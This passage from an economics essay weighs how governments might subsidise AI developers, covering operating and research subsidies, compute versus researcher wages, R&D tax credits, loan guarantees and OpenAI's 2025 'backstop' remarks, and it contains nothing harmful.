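| Subsidy for existing firms' research | 2.34% | +0.6% |
| Subsidy for existing firms' operating costs | 2.24% | −0.2% |
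| Subsidy for new firms' entry | 2.25% | −1.6% |
| Best tax on operations | 2.54% | +1.4% |

The operating subsidy does harm because it encourages firms to keep products they were about to drop. Poor innovators own a disproportionate share of these products, so skilled workers stay at those firms instead of moving to research elsewhere. The research subsidy does better, but it goes to good and poor innovators alike, and it pushes up skilled wages, which discourages new firms. The tax, set at 69% of fixed operating costs, or about 8% of revenue, works in the opposite way to the operating subsidy by driving out the weakest products and freeing their staff for research.

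The poor result for new firms does not necessarily contradict Howell's findings. The entry subsidy in the model goes to every new firm, whereas the Department of Energy picked on average fewer than two winners from eleven applicants. The entry subsidy is also very large, at 65% of the cost. Acemoglu and colleagues found that a rate of 18% would raise welfare very slightly.

Acemoglu and colleagues' numbers depend heavily on their assumptions. If only 46% of the staff who run existing products are skilled, the gain from the best mix of taxes and subsidies falls from 1.4% to 0.02%, because far fewer of those workers can move into research. In a 2013 draft, a research subsidy worth 5% of GDP reduced welfare by about 1.5%, but in the published version a large research subsidy raises it. The model also leaves out the cost of raising taxes and the disruption while firms close. Because the estimated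 loss from the operating subsidy is small to begin with, it is better evidence of how such a subsidy can do harm than of how much harm it does.

That mechanism could operate in AI through chips as well as people. A developer can switch its chips between research and serving customers, much as firms in the model divide their skilled workers between research and management. If a subsidy keeps a weak developer in business while chips are scarce, that developer keeps chips that a better one could use. The loss is smaller if manufacturers can produce more chips.

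### When running costs are worth paying

If a developer would otherwise close, a payment towards its running costs supports work that would not happen without the money, just as a payment for a new project does. The government then has to ask whether the work is worth continuing and why nobody else will pay for it.

A short crisis can justify subsidising running costs. Suppose a laboratory that costs $2 million a month to run loses its main customer and expects a new contract in six months. Keeping it open until then would cost $12 million. If it closes, its researchers will find other jobs, and rebuilding an equivalent team later might cost $25 million in recruitment and lost time. Keeping the laboratory open would be cheaper, provided that the contract arrives. A bank that believed the forecast should be willing to lend the $12 million, so the case for public money is strongest when lenders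 have stopped lending to everyone. If only this laboratory cannot borrow, the reason may be that the contract is unlikely to arrive.

The damage from breaking up a team is also easy to exaggerate. When AI researchers change employers, they take with them much of the knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which experiments failed and why the training software has its current settings. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, closing weak firms is beneficial because their skilled people move to other firms. Society loses only what the researchers could do as a team but not separately, plus the time they spend looking for work.

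Non-profit developers need help with running costs for longer. A university group that gives its model away may have to pay for storage, maintenance and security fixes for as long as people use it, and it has no sales to cover them. If governments fund only new projects, the group has to keep starting new models to pay its staff, and may neglect the one that people already depend on. Free chips will not help it much if it cannot afford an engineer to run them. The public-goods argument for subsidies applies to maintaining a freely available model as much as to building it. A grant for several years, with a review before each renewal, would suit such a group better than a series of project grants. The review would let the government stop paying for a model that few people still use.

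### The expectation of rescue

Expecting help in a crisis also affects what firms do before the crisis. Economists say a firm has a soft budget constraint when it expects someone else to cover its losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term to describe state-owned firms in socialist economies, whose managers had little reason to control costs because the state would cover any losses.

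Suppose a developer can sign a $100 million compute contract that it cannot cancel. It would earn $140 million from the capacity if demand is strong and $40 million if demand is weak, and the two are equally likely. Its average earnings would be $90 million, so it should not sign. Now suppose its owners expect the government to cover any shortfall. They would make $40 million if demand is strong and lose nothing if it is weak, so signing would gain them $20 million on average. The government would pay $30 million on average, so the owners and the government together would still lose $10 million.

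Developers may not believe a government that says it will never pay. If a developer gets into trouble, so do its customers and suppliers, and a rescue may do less damage than a collapse. The pressure to rescue a developer grows with the size of its commitments, and Anthropic's already run to hundreds of billions of dollars. To limit the problem, a government can set out in advance who qualifies for emergency help and for how long, and insist that shareholders lose their money before taxpayers do. The danger is much smaller with a university group or a small charity, because few other organisations would suffer if the government stopped supporting it.

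Repeated grants could create a milder form of the same dependence. Most firms in Howell's data applied only once, but seven each submitted more than 50 applications. A firm can get better at winning grants without getting better at selling products. Each further award also has less effect, which is a reason to limit how many one firm can receive.

### The same chips can do both

British officials could at least verify that a firm had bought the building or machine it had applied for. This is harder with compute, because a developer can use the same chips to train a model one week and serve customers the next. Suppose a developer rents 1,000 chips and uses 600 for training and 400 for serving customers. The government gives it another 300, on condition that it uses them only for training. The developer moves half of its existing training to the new chips and uses the 300 it has freed to serve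 customers. It still uses 600 chips for training, but now uses 700 to serve customers. Its records correctly show that it used the subsidised chips only for training, yet the government has in effect paid for running costs.

The condition would have more effect if the grant were larger than the developer's own training programme. If the grant were 900 chips for training only, the developer would have to train on at least 300 more chips than it had planned, or leave some idle.

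Treating training as investment and inference as a running cost is also unreliable. Developers run finished models to produce synthetic data, which they use to train new models. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts it according to how well each attempt scored. Making the attempts is the same kind of work as answering customers, and it can take up most of the computing time. Training looks much like a running cost when a developer's models go out of date within months and it has to keep training new ones just to retain its customers.

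If a government paid more for training than for inference, developers would have a reason to label inference as training. Canada avoids this by refunding both at the same rate. A government could also compare the size of the proposed project with the recipient's existing work, instead of classifying each job. A university group that has never used more than 16 chips cannot free up much of its own capacity when it receives 256 for three months.

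## Is it better to lower the cost of credit or the cost of wages?

A subsidy should target the market that is failing. If a developer cannot start a good project because it cannot borrow enough, the government could lend it the money or guarantee a loan. A wage subsidy can help when people who could be working have no jobs, or when employers train too few people because trained staff may leave for a competitor. Experienced AI researchers are rarely short of work, so subsidising their wages would mostly pay for jobs that already exist. A wage subsidy meant to encourage training makes more sense for beginners.

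If the market failure is that knowledge spreads to competitors, the government wants more research, whatever mix of people and chips produces it, so neither credit nor wages is the obvious thing to subsidise.

Lowering the interest rate also does not necessarily let a developer borrow more. Suppose a developer has borrowed $10 million at 8% interest, the most it can borrow against its assets. If the government lowers the rate to 5%, the developer saves $300,000 a year but still cannot borrow more than $10 million. Lenders often set such limits because they cannot tell good borrowers from bad ones, and a lower rate does not help them do so.

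### When research money raises pay

When a government pays for research, it increases the demand for researchers. If few more are available, employers compete for the same people, and part of the money goes to higher salaries. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect by comparing changes in US federal research spending with the pay of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a large household survey. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, gives the example of 1980 to 1984, when federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of GDP during a military build-up. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%.

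When researchers' pay rises, a given sum buys less research. If spending on researchers rises by 10% and their pay rises by 4%, employers get only about 6% more of their time. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what public research money achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. Companies that receive no public money also have to pay researchers more, so they may do less research.

Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reports that electrical and mechanical engineers also gained over the study's period, 1968 to 1994, while civil, mining and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. This makes a general rise in engineers' pay an unlikely explanation. But the government also bought more aircraft and weapons during the build-up of the early 1980s, and manufacturers needed engineers to produce them, which may explain some of the rise in pay.

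ITIF (2019), a US think tank, summarises a later study by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, which found that a 10% increase in public defence research raised private research spending by 4.3%. That is hard to reconcile with Goolsbee's conclusion that public money displaces private work. However, the spending figure alone does not show how much of the increase went into salaries.

Studies that compare subsidised firms with unsubsidised ones can easily miss the effect on pay. Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, explains that such studies usually remove any change that affects all firms in the same year, such as a rise in researchers' pay. Howell's comparisons of winning and losing applicants have the same problem. If the grants had raised pay throughout an industry, they would have made research more expensive for the losers too, and the winners would have looked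 more successful by comparison.

Goolsbee's percentages do not apply directly to AI, because salaries made up most research spending in his data but only about a tenth of Anthropic's recorded expenses in the third quarter of 2026. A general subsidy for AI research would therefore put less money into salaries and more into compute, where sellers may also raise their prices. A subsidy that paid only for researchers' wages would be much more exposed to the wage increases he found.

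### Training more researchers

Romer argued that governments should increase the number of researchers instead of the demand for them. If the number is fixed, more spending on researchers can only raise their average pay. He claimed only that American universities were slow to respond, not that the number could never grow. The United States awarded no more undergraduate engineering degrees in 1995 than in 1981, and he suspected that universities discouraged students from taking science courses because expanding science departments would upset other departments.

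He proposed paying universities about $1 billion a year to produce 100,000 more science and engineering graduates, or $10,000 for each extra degree. He also proposed national exams to show what graduates had learned, and fellowships of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study. Students could take the fellowships to whichever university offered the most useful training.

Later evidence supports him on the short run. *Defensive Hiring*, a study of American inventors, measures the financial return to research by the market value of patents. When that value rises by 1% in a field, the number of inventors applying for patents rises by only 0.14%. If researchers respond to salaries in the same way, a 10% increase in the total wage bill would raise pay by almost 9% and the number of researchers by little more than 1%. The response also fell over time, from 0.17% in 1970–1995 to 0.07% in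 1996–2019. Bound and Morales (2016), in *Workforce Trends in Computer Science*, describe the older view among economists that labour supply responds little to pay at first but quite strongly over a longer period, once universities have trained more people.

Training seems to produce inventions eventually. Van Reenen cites a study of Finland, which expanded its technical universities in the 1960s and 1970s. People who grew up near one were more likely to become engineers, and three new universities raised the number of US patents by Finnish inventors by about 20%. But a student who starts a degree in 2027 will probably not lead AI research before the early 2030s, and by then the work may need different skills.

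Immigration is quicker than training new researchers. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded to foreign citizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000 a year, while the number awarded to US citizens rose from 8,000 to about 10,000. A government that makes it easier for trained AI researchers to move to the country could relieve a shortage at little public cost. But that country's gain is partly another country's loss, because immigration moves researchers without training any.

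The doubling of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) budget shows what can happen when funding grows faster than the research system can absorb it. Annual spending rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, put the real increase at 76% when adjusted for consumer prices and 66% when adjusted for biomedical research costs. The gap suggests that rising research costs used up only a small part of the money. Laboratories found many more junior researchers, largely from abroad, but the number of senior researchers who led projects barely changed.

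Even so, Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the extra money raised scientific output. They could not observe what would have happened without it, so it may have helped. When the budget stopped growing, the junior researchers found few permanent jobs, and the success rate for first-time grant applicants fell from 20.5% in 2003 to 14.7% in 2006. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend increasing research budgets gradually, because opening five laboratories at once is likely to cause more than five times as much disruption as opening one.

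### How lower wages can help a firm that cannot borrow

Lower labour costs can help a firm that has reached its borrowing limit, although economists usually treat wage subsidies and credit subsidies as answers to different problems. *Optimal Development Policies with Financial Frictions* (Itskhoki and Moll, 2019) shows this in a model of a developing economy where entrepreneurs can borrow only in proportion to their wealth, so a good entrepreneur with little money runs a business that is too small.

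Suppose one of them has $10 million, and a bank will lend her a dollar for every dollar of her own, so she runs the business with $20 million of capital. In a year it sells $8 million of goods and pays $5 million in wages and $500,000 in interest, at 5% on the loan. If she reinvests the whole profit of $2.5 million, she starts the next year with $12.5 million of her own and $25 million in total.

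Now suppose wages are 10% lower. Her profit rises to $3 million, and she starts the next year with $26 million of capital. The bank matches the $500,000 she saved on wages, so she has $1 million more capital. To save her the same $500,000 through cheaper credit, the government would have to cut her interest rate from 5% to zero.

In the model, the best policy holds down wages in the early years, then favours workers once entrepreneurs have built up enough wealth. Workers lose at first, but as businesses acquire more capital, each worker produces more and employers eventually pay more. Moll and Itskhoki (2013), in *Financial Frictions and Industrial Policies*, found that the early policy is more useful when entrepreneurs start with less capital. In a 2014 working paper, Itskhoki and Moll conclude that subsidised credit may also be worth using.

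This argument is hard to apply to AI. Epoch AI's study of finance found that leading developers have little trouble raising money, so the argument can apply only to smaller ones. Wages are also a much smaller expense than compute. In the first half of 2025, a 10% cut in wages would have reduced Z.ai's costs by about 2%, compared with 6% for a 10% cut in the price of compute.

The larger difficulty is that cheaper labour helps the entrepreneur invest only if she keeps the savings. In the model, the government makes labour cheaper by increasing its supply. If it instead subsidised AI researchers' wages and their number hardly changed, they could bargain for higher pay and take most of the subsidy, leaving their employer with little more to invest. Training and immigration are closer to the policy in the model because they increase the number of researchers, which can hold down pay. If officials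 can already identify developers that have good projects but cannot borrow, a cash grant would reach them sooner than any policy on wages.

### Cheap credit for last year's best firms

Credit subsidies address the borrowing problem directly, but they can outlast the reason for them. *Well-intended policies* (Buera, Moll and Shin, 2013) also starts with productive entrepreneurs who cannot borrow enough. A government correctly identifies them and gives them subsidised loans. They expand, capital moves away from less productive firms, and national output rises.

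Over time, good entrepreneurs stop being exceptional, and new ones appear who were not in business when the government chose whom to subsidise. If the original recipients keep the subsidies, the support no longer goes to the firms that use capital best.

Suppose the original recipients can borrow at 2% and everyone else pays 8%. One recipient used to earn 15% a year on its capital but now earns 3%. On a $10 million loan it makes $300,000 and pays $200,000 in interest, so it stays open. A newcomer could earn 7%, or $700,000, with the same money, but it would owe $800,000 in interest, so it does not start. The economy loses $400,000 of output a year because the capital stays with the recipient.

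*Well-Intended Policies* (Shin, Moll and Buera, 2011), an earlier version of the model, describes new productive entrepreneurs as facing a tax while older firms keep their subsidies. In that model, the policy eventually leaves income, productivity and capital lower than they would have been without it. The government chooses well at first but does harm because it does not revise its choice later, whereas operating subsidies in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues go to weak firms from the start.

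The model assumes that governments find it hard to withdraw a subsidy, which is often true but not inevitable. A loan for one project ends when the developer repays it. A permanent right to borrow cheaply would be especially risky in AI, because AI models become outdated so quickly. Governments that want to support particular companies could require them to compete for that support again every two or three years, on the same terms as companies that have never received help.

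Offering cheap credit to everyone would avoid favouring the original recipients, but it could reduce output. *Falling Interest Rates and Credit Misallocation* (Asriyan, Laeven and colleagues, 2022) shows that lower interest rates can either raise or reduce output when the supply of capital cannot expand freely. Lower rates let productive firms borrow more, but they also encourage less productive firms to invest, as the paper's 2021 draft explains. The extra demand raises the price of equipment, so a productive firm already at its borrowing limit can afford less of it.

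The same could happen with accelerators while they are scarce, though the risk is smaller in a small country, whose orders hardly affect the world price.

### Tax breaks for equipment

Tax incentives for equipment give some evidence on whether a shortage of cash holds firms back. From 2001, the United States let companies immediately deduct more of the cost of new equipment, a policy known as bonus depreciation.

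Getting a tax saving sooner is worth most to firms that are short of cash. In the earlier example of Canada's deduction, a company that can borrow at 7% gains about C$31,000 by saving its C$250,000 of tax at once instead of over five years. A company that would have to pay 20% to raise the money gains about C$71,000.

*Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) used data on more than 120,000 American firms to compare industries that buy long-lived equipment, which gain most from an early deduction, with industries whose equipment wears out sooner. Bonus depreciation raised investment in eligible equipment by 10.4% between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9% between 2008 and 2010. Small firms responded 95% more than large ones, and firms with little cash also responded more strongly. Firms invested more when the deduction reduced their tax bill immediately but hardly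 reacted when the benefit came only in later years.

These results suggest that many small firms lack cash. They also suggest that a deduction is a poor way to help a young AI developer, which may have no taxable profits and own no chips. Even a profitable developer that owns chips gains less from a deduction than a company that buys long-lived machinery, because the tax system already lets developers write off chips within a few years. A cash payment would avoid these problems.

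Equipment subsidies can increase employment, although people also worry that the equipment will replace workers. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) examined the same tax break using census records of American factories. Factories that benefited more bought more equipment and also employed more people, particularly production workers. Cheaper equipment lowered production costs, so the factories expanded and needed more staff. But the policy did not raise average pay or productivity, so workers gained mainly through extra jobs.

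AI researchers are much harder to find than production workers. If a compute subsidy led laboratories to look for more researchers, as the factories looked for more workers, it could raise salaries instead of employment. Whether laboratories would want more researchers depends on how easily compute can replace them.

### Can compute replace researchers?

Researchers can save compute by designing better experiments, and developers can save researchers' time by running more experiments to see which ideas work. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute and a developer responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Economists call the inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If it is zero, the developer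 needs them in a fixed proportion, like drivers and taxis.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate for leading AI developers. They wanted to know whether AI systems that could do research would speed up progress without more chips, but a government choosing a subsidy needs the same number. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and fitted the equation

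ln(K/H) = a + σ ln(w/r)

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is average pay, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, and compute per employee rose even faster than the price ratio. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that compute replaces researchers easily.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced total compute with the number of experiments a developer could run at close to the size of its best model, because each such experiment needs more compute as models grow. On this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to staff, yet developers still spent a growing share of their money on them. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that developers need experiments and researchers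 in nearly fixed proportions.

Both estimates are weak. The first depends heavily on how Whitfill and Wu price compute. When they calculated the price differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the value of 1 that divides substitutes from complements. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a margin of error that includes values below 1. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute for every developer. The number of large experiments in their data therefore never changes, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

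Other research has not settled how easily compute can replace researchers. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes an elasticity of 1 in its main model, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to researchers. The second paper also studies AI systems that do research tasks. Whitfill and Wu assumed that such systems contributed nothing before 2025. If AI now does some of this work, compute can replace some researchers directly, and elasticity estimates based on earlier years may be too low.

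The difference matters a great deal for a subsidy. Suppose a developer has a fixed research budget of $100 million and spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on researchers. The government offers to pay 20% of the cost of either compute or researchers. The table shows how each subsidy would change the developer's use of both, if their market prices stayed the same.

| Elasticity | Compute subsidy: compute used | Compute subsidy: researchers | Wage subsidy: compute used | Wage subsidy: researchers |
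|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | +42% | −20% | −14% | +52% |
| 0.89 | +24% | +1% | +1% | +23% |
| 0 | +14% | +14% | +9% | +9% |

With an elasticity of 2.58, the developer shifts strongly towards whichever input the government subsidises. A compute subsidy would therefore reduce demand for researchers, which helps if they are scarce. A wage subsidy would instead lead the developer to try to hire 50% more researchers. If it could not find them, the subsidy would mostly raise researchers' pay.

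With an elasticity of zero, either subsidy lets the developer do more research with the same mixture of inputs. The compute subsidy has a larger effect only because compute takes up more of the budget, so a 20% subsidy is worth more. But a developer that cannot hire 14% more researchers cannot make good use of 14% more compute either. It might raise salaries to attract researchers from its competitors, and part of the compute subsidy would then go towards researchers' pay. In that case, governments would do better to increase the supply of researchers before subsidising compute on a large scale.

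### How research tax reliefs treat the two

Britain and the United States each give a tax credit for research spending that applies the same rate to researchers' wages and rented compute.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' wages | Count, including share awards when the government taxes them as pay | Count, but only pay in money |
| Compute rented for research | Counts | Counts since April 2023 |
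| Chips the developer buys | Do not count | Do not count |
| Compute for serving customers | Does not count | Does not count |
| Main rate | 14% of spending above half the average of the previous three years | 20% of all qualifying spending, before tax |

The American rate is for the simplified version of the credit. Separately, both countries let companies immediately write off the cost of chips they buy.

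The rates differ more than they appear to. A British developer that spends an extra £1 million on research receives a credit of £200,000. A profitable company pays 25% tax on that credit, which leaves £150,000. An American developer that spends an extra $1 million receives $140,000 in the first year, but the spending also raises the base for the next three years. If the developer keeps spending above the base, this reduces its credit by about $23,000 in each of those years. Its gain over the four years is therefore $70,000, before any other tax adjustments.

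The British credit is also more useful to a company without profits, because the government can pay it in cash. In the United States, a loss-making company normally has to carry the credit forward until it owes tax, although a young company with low sales can use up to $500,000 of it a year against its payroll taxes. Zwick and Mahon's finding that firms respond to immediate savings and largely ignore later ones suggests that many American start-ups will do little extra research in response to the credit.

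Equal treatment makes sense when a government does not know how easily compute can replace researchers, since it leaves the choice to the developer. Higher salaries can still absorb part of the money, however, and developers gain by describing ordinary work as research. Romer reported in 2001 that American tax authorities rejected 20% to 30% of the spending that firms claimed. Checking may be harder in AI, where the same engineers and chips are often used for both research and ordinary work.

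## When do loans, guarantees and equity stakes make sense?

A grant or a tax credit costs the government the same amount whether the project succeeds or fails. A loan, a guarantee or a purchase of shares may cost it nothing if the project goes well, which makes them look cheap. Whether they are also useful depends on why private lenders have not already supplied the money. Economists have two opposite theories, one in which lenders turn away good projects and one in which they fund too many bad ones.

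### Too little lending or too much

The better-known theory, from *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981), starts from the fact that borrowers know more than banks about the risk of their own projects.

Suppose a bank needs to get back an average of $10.5 million on each $10 million it lends. Half its applicants have a safe project that returns $11.2 million for certain. The other half have a risky project that returns $14 million four times out of five and otherwise nothing, which also averages $11.2 million. The bank cannot tell them apart. A safe borrower can pay at most 12% interest. At that rate the bank collects $11.2 million on nine loans out of ten, an average of $10.08 million per loan, so it loses money. If it charges more, the safe borrowers stop applying, and it has to charge the risky ones about 31% to break even. None of the safe projects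 goes ahead, even though each would return more than the $10.5 million the bank needs.

A higher interest rate can tempt a borrower to choose a riskier project, because the bank bears much of the loss if the project fails. Stiglitz and Weiss showed that, partly for this reason, a bank may keep its rate down and refuse some applicants, even if they offer to pay more.

*Too much investment* (De Meza and Webb, 1987) reached the opposite conclusion by assuming that projects differ in their chance of success. Suppose a successful project returns $16 million and a failed one returns nothing. Good projects succeed 90% of the time and poor ones 60%. A poor project returns only $9.6 million on average, so nobody should fund it. But if half the applicants have poor projects and the bank cannot tell which, it can break even by charging everyone 40% interest. The owner of a poor project then keeps $2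 million if it succeeds and owes nothing if it fails, an average gain of $1.2 million. If she could earn $1 million elsewhere, she will still apply for the loan, and the good borrowers' interest will cover the bank's losses on her.

More expensive credit would solve this problem. If a tax on borrowing raised the rate to 45%, her average gain would fall to $900,000 and she would take the other job, while the owner of a good project would still expect to gain $1.35 million. A subsidy would instead attract even worse projects.

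Stiglitz and Weiss's theory also assumes that firms can only borrow. In the first example, an investor could pay $10 million for 94% of the project's returns. That share is worth about $10.5 million on average for both safe and risky projects, so the investor does not need to tell them apart. De Meza and Webb found that firms in this position would sell shares instead of borrowing. But investors can also be misled about how much a project will earn. *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing* (Stiglitz, 1995) considers entrepreneurs who know more than investors about both the average return and the risk, which is probably true of most AI developers.

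### Which theory fits AI developers?

| What a government could observe | If lenders fund too few projects | If lenders fund too many |
|---|---|---|
| A rejected developer offers to pay more | Lenders still refuse | Lenders agree at a high enough rate |
| Interest rates rise | Safer developers stop borrowing, so defaults become more common | Weaker developers stop borrowing, so defaults become less common |
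| Projects that only just obtained a loan | Earn more than the money cost | Earn less than the money cost |

The evidence on defaults needs care, because a higher rate also makes any loan harder to repay.

The largest developers have little trouble raising money, so they do not look like the rejected borrowers in Stiglitz and Weiss's theory. Some cloud companies that serve them pay much more than the roughly 8.5% Anthropic pays on its junior debt. Horowitz's opinion column *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* cites a Reuters report that yields on some bonds from the cloud company CoreWeave had approached 18%. That suggests investors will lend to CoreWeave but think it might fail.

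The best evidence that AI companies do face a shortage of credit comes from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* describes many AI clouds and model developers as growing faster than their balance sheets and credit records can support. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later*, reports that Nvidia also argues that even long-term contracts with customers have often failed to secure finance for compute. But Nvidia sells chips to these companies, so it has an interest in blaming their financing problems on a shortage of credit. Lenders may instead doubt that the customers will be able to pay for the whole contract.

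There is little evidence either way for small developers. A government that offered guarantees could gather some by charging a higher fee in one round than in the next and comparing how many borrowers defaulted in each.

### What a guarantee costs

Suppose a developer wants to borrow $1 billion for five years and repay the principal at the end. Lenders would charge 9% interest, or 5% if the government guaranteed the loan. The guarantee would cut the developer's annual interest from $90 million to $50 million, saving it $200 million over five years.

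Now suppose there is a 25% chance that the developer pays its interest but cannot repay the loan, and that the lender recovers 40% of the money by selling the developer's assets. The government would then have to pay the other $600 million. Its average loss is a quarter of that, or $150 million.

It may seem that the developer gains more than the government loses. To compare the two amounts properly, they have to be converted into today's money, because the interest savings arrive every year and the loss comes only at the end:

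| | Total over five years | Value today at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Interest the developer saves | $200m | $173m |
| Government's average loss | $150m | $118m |

Private lenders wanted extra interest worth $173 million to accept an expected loss of $118 million. The remaining $55 million compensates them for risk, because an AI developer is most likely to default when the whole industry is in trouble, and lenders would then be losing money on other investments too.

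A guarantee moves this risk to taxpayers, but the US federal budget does not count it. Since the early 1990s, budget rules have required agencies to discount future losses on loans and guarantees at the interest rate on government debt. If that rate is 5%, the guarantee costs $118 million in the budget. The Congressional Budget Office also publishes "fair-value" estimates, which include the market price of risk and would put the cost at $173 million. An agency that charged the developer a fee of $118 million could therefore report that the guarantee cost nothing, although the developer would receive a $55 million subsidy.

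Charging the full $173 million fee would remove the subsidy. A developer that could already borrow at 9% would have no reason to apply, but one that lenders had refused at any interest rate might still want the guarantee. Charging the full fee is therefore a way to find the borrowers Stiglitz and Weiss described, provided officials can judge whether their projects are good.

Without a fee, most of the money could go to developers that did not need it. If the government guaranteed ten of these loans and lenders would have made eight of them anyway, it would lose $1.5 billion on average to produce two extra loans, or $750 million per extra loan. It could also guarantee only 80% of each loan, so that the lender bears a fifth of any loss and has a reason to check the borrower carefully.

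### Why chips make poor security

The 40% recovery in this example may be too optimistic if the developer's main assets are chips. Suppose it buys $1.25 billion of chips with the $1 billion loan and some of its own money, and their resale value falls by 30% a year:

| End of year | Resale value of chips | Debt, if repaid at the end | Debt, if repaid in equal parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $875m | $1,000m | $800m |
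| 2 | $613m | $1,000m | $600m |
| 3 | $429m | $1,000m | $400m |
| 4 | $300m | $1,000m | $200m |
| 5 | $210m | $1,000m, now due | Nothing |

If the developer defaults at the end of the fifth year, selling the chips would recover only 21% of the debt. At a 20% recovery rate, the government's average loss rises from $150 million to $200 million. Repaying $200 million a year would keep the debt below the value of the chips throughout, but a young developer may not earn enough to do that.

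Resale prices could also fall much faster than 30% a year. If the developer fails because demand for AI has fallen, other companies will be selling their chips at the same time. Land, buildings and power connections are better security because they can serve several generations of chips, although they too lose value if nobody wants another data centre.

### Lessons from other public lenders

The US Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar-panel maker Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011. It also lent $465 million to the carmaker Tesla, which repaid the money in 2013, nine years early. Taxpayers lost most of the Solyndra loan but earned only interest on the Tesla loan, even though Tesla later became one of the world's most valuable companies.

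The department puts its losses across the whole portfolio at roughly 3% of the money it paid out. This is far below the 15% average loss in the example above, but it does not show that the programme worked, because a public lender can keep its losses low by choosing projects that private lenders would also have funded. Many of the department's loans went to solar and wind farms that had already agreed to sell their electricity to a utility for decades. A data centre with a 20-year lease has a similar long-term contract, but a young AI developer is a less reliable customer than a utility.

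A French scheme provides better evidence on whether guarantees change what firms do. France opened the scheme to more industries in 1995, and *Entrepreneurship and Credit Constraints* (Lelarge, Sraer and Thesmar, 2010) compares new firms in those industries with new firms elsewhere. The guarantees helped firms borrow more, pay less interest and grow faster, but also made them more likely to go bankrupt. The faster growth suggests that some firms had been short of credit, as Stiglitz and Weiss would expect, while the bankruptcies suggest that cheap credit also encouraged risk-taking. These were mostly small, ordinary businesses, so the study is a better guide to a scheme for AI start-ups than to one for OpenAI.

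Japanese public lenders already support the power supply for American AI. Japan agreed to commit up to $550 billion to American infrastructure in a trade deal that lowered US tariffs on Japanese goods. Its state-run bank has approved loans for gas plants in Ohio, Texas and Pennsylvania that should power AI data centres, according to Mint's *How a trade deal With Japan could change the face of US energy*. A state agency will also insure loans from private banks. The US president personally approves each project. An analyst told Mint that cheap public loans could crowd out private investors in energy. Like the projects that received the Department of Energy's safest loans, the plants may be profitable but add little to what private companies would have built.

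### OpenAI and the "backstop"

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Christopher Lehane, sent the White House a letter with two requests that people later confused. Lehane (2025) asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, server production and parts for the electricity grid. He also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees, but for manufacturers of goods such as transformers and copper products.

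OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November that a government "backstop" could lower the cost of finance and let a company borrow more against the same assets. When the Journal asked whether she meant a federal backstop, she answered "Exactly", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. The second benefit matters more to a developer that has reached its borrowing limit.

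Friar mentioned the uncertain lifespan of AI data centres as a reason for the guarantee, according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). But that uncertainty would remain if the government took it on, and it would make the guarantee more expensive for taxpayers.

She withdrew the suggestion the same evening, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. The next day David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI, reasoning that if one of the several leading US developers failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers", in a post quoted by Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only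 for chip factories.

Altman's denial was consistent with Lehane's letter, but it did not cover the tax credit, which OpenAI kept asking for. The credit sounded less like a bailout than a guarantee did, but would probably cost the government more. It was worth 35% of eligible costs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). If it covered the whole $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, the government would pay $13.3 billion. Lehane put OpenAI's planned investment at more than $400 billion over three years, so the credit could have cost up to $140 billion for OpenAI alone. For each $1 billion of eligible spending, the credit would cost $350 million, compared with an average loss of $150 million on the guarantee in the earlier example.

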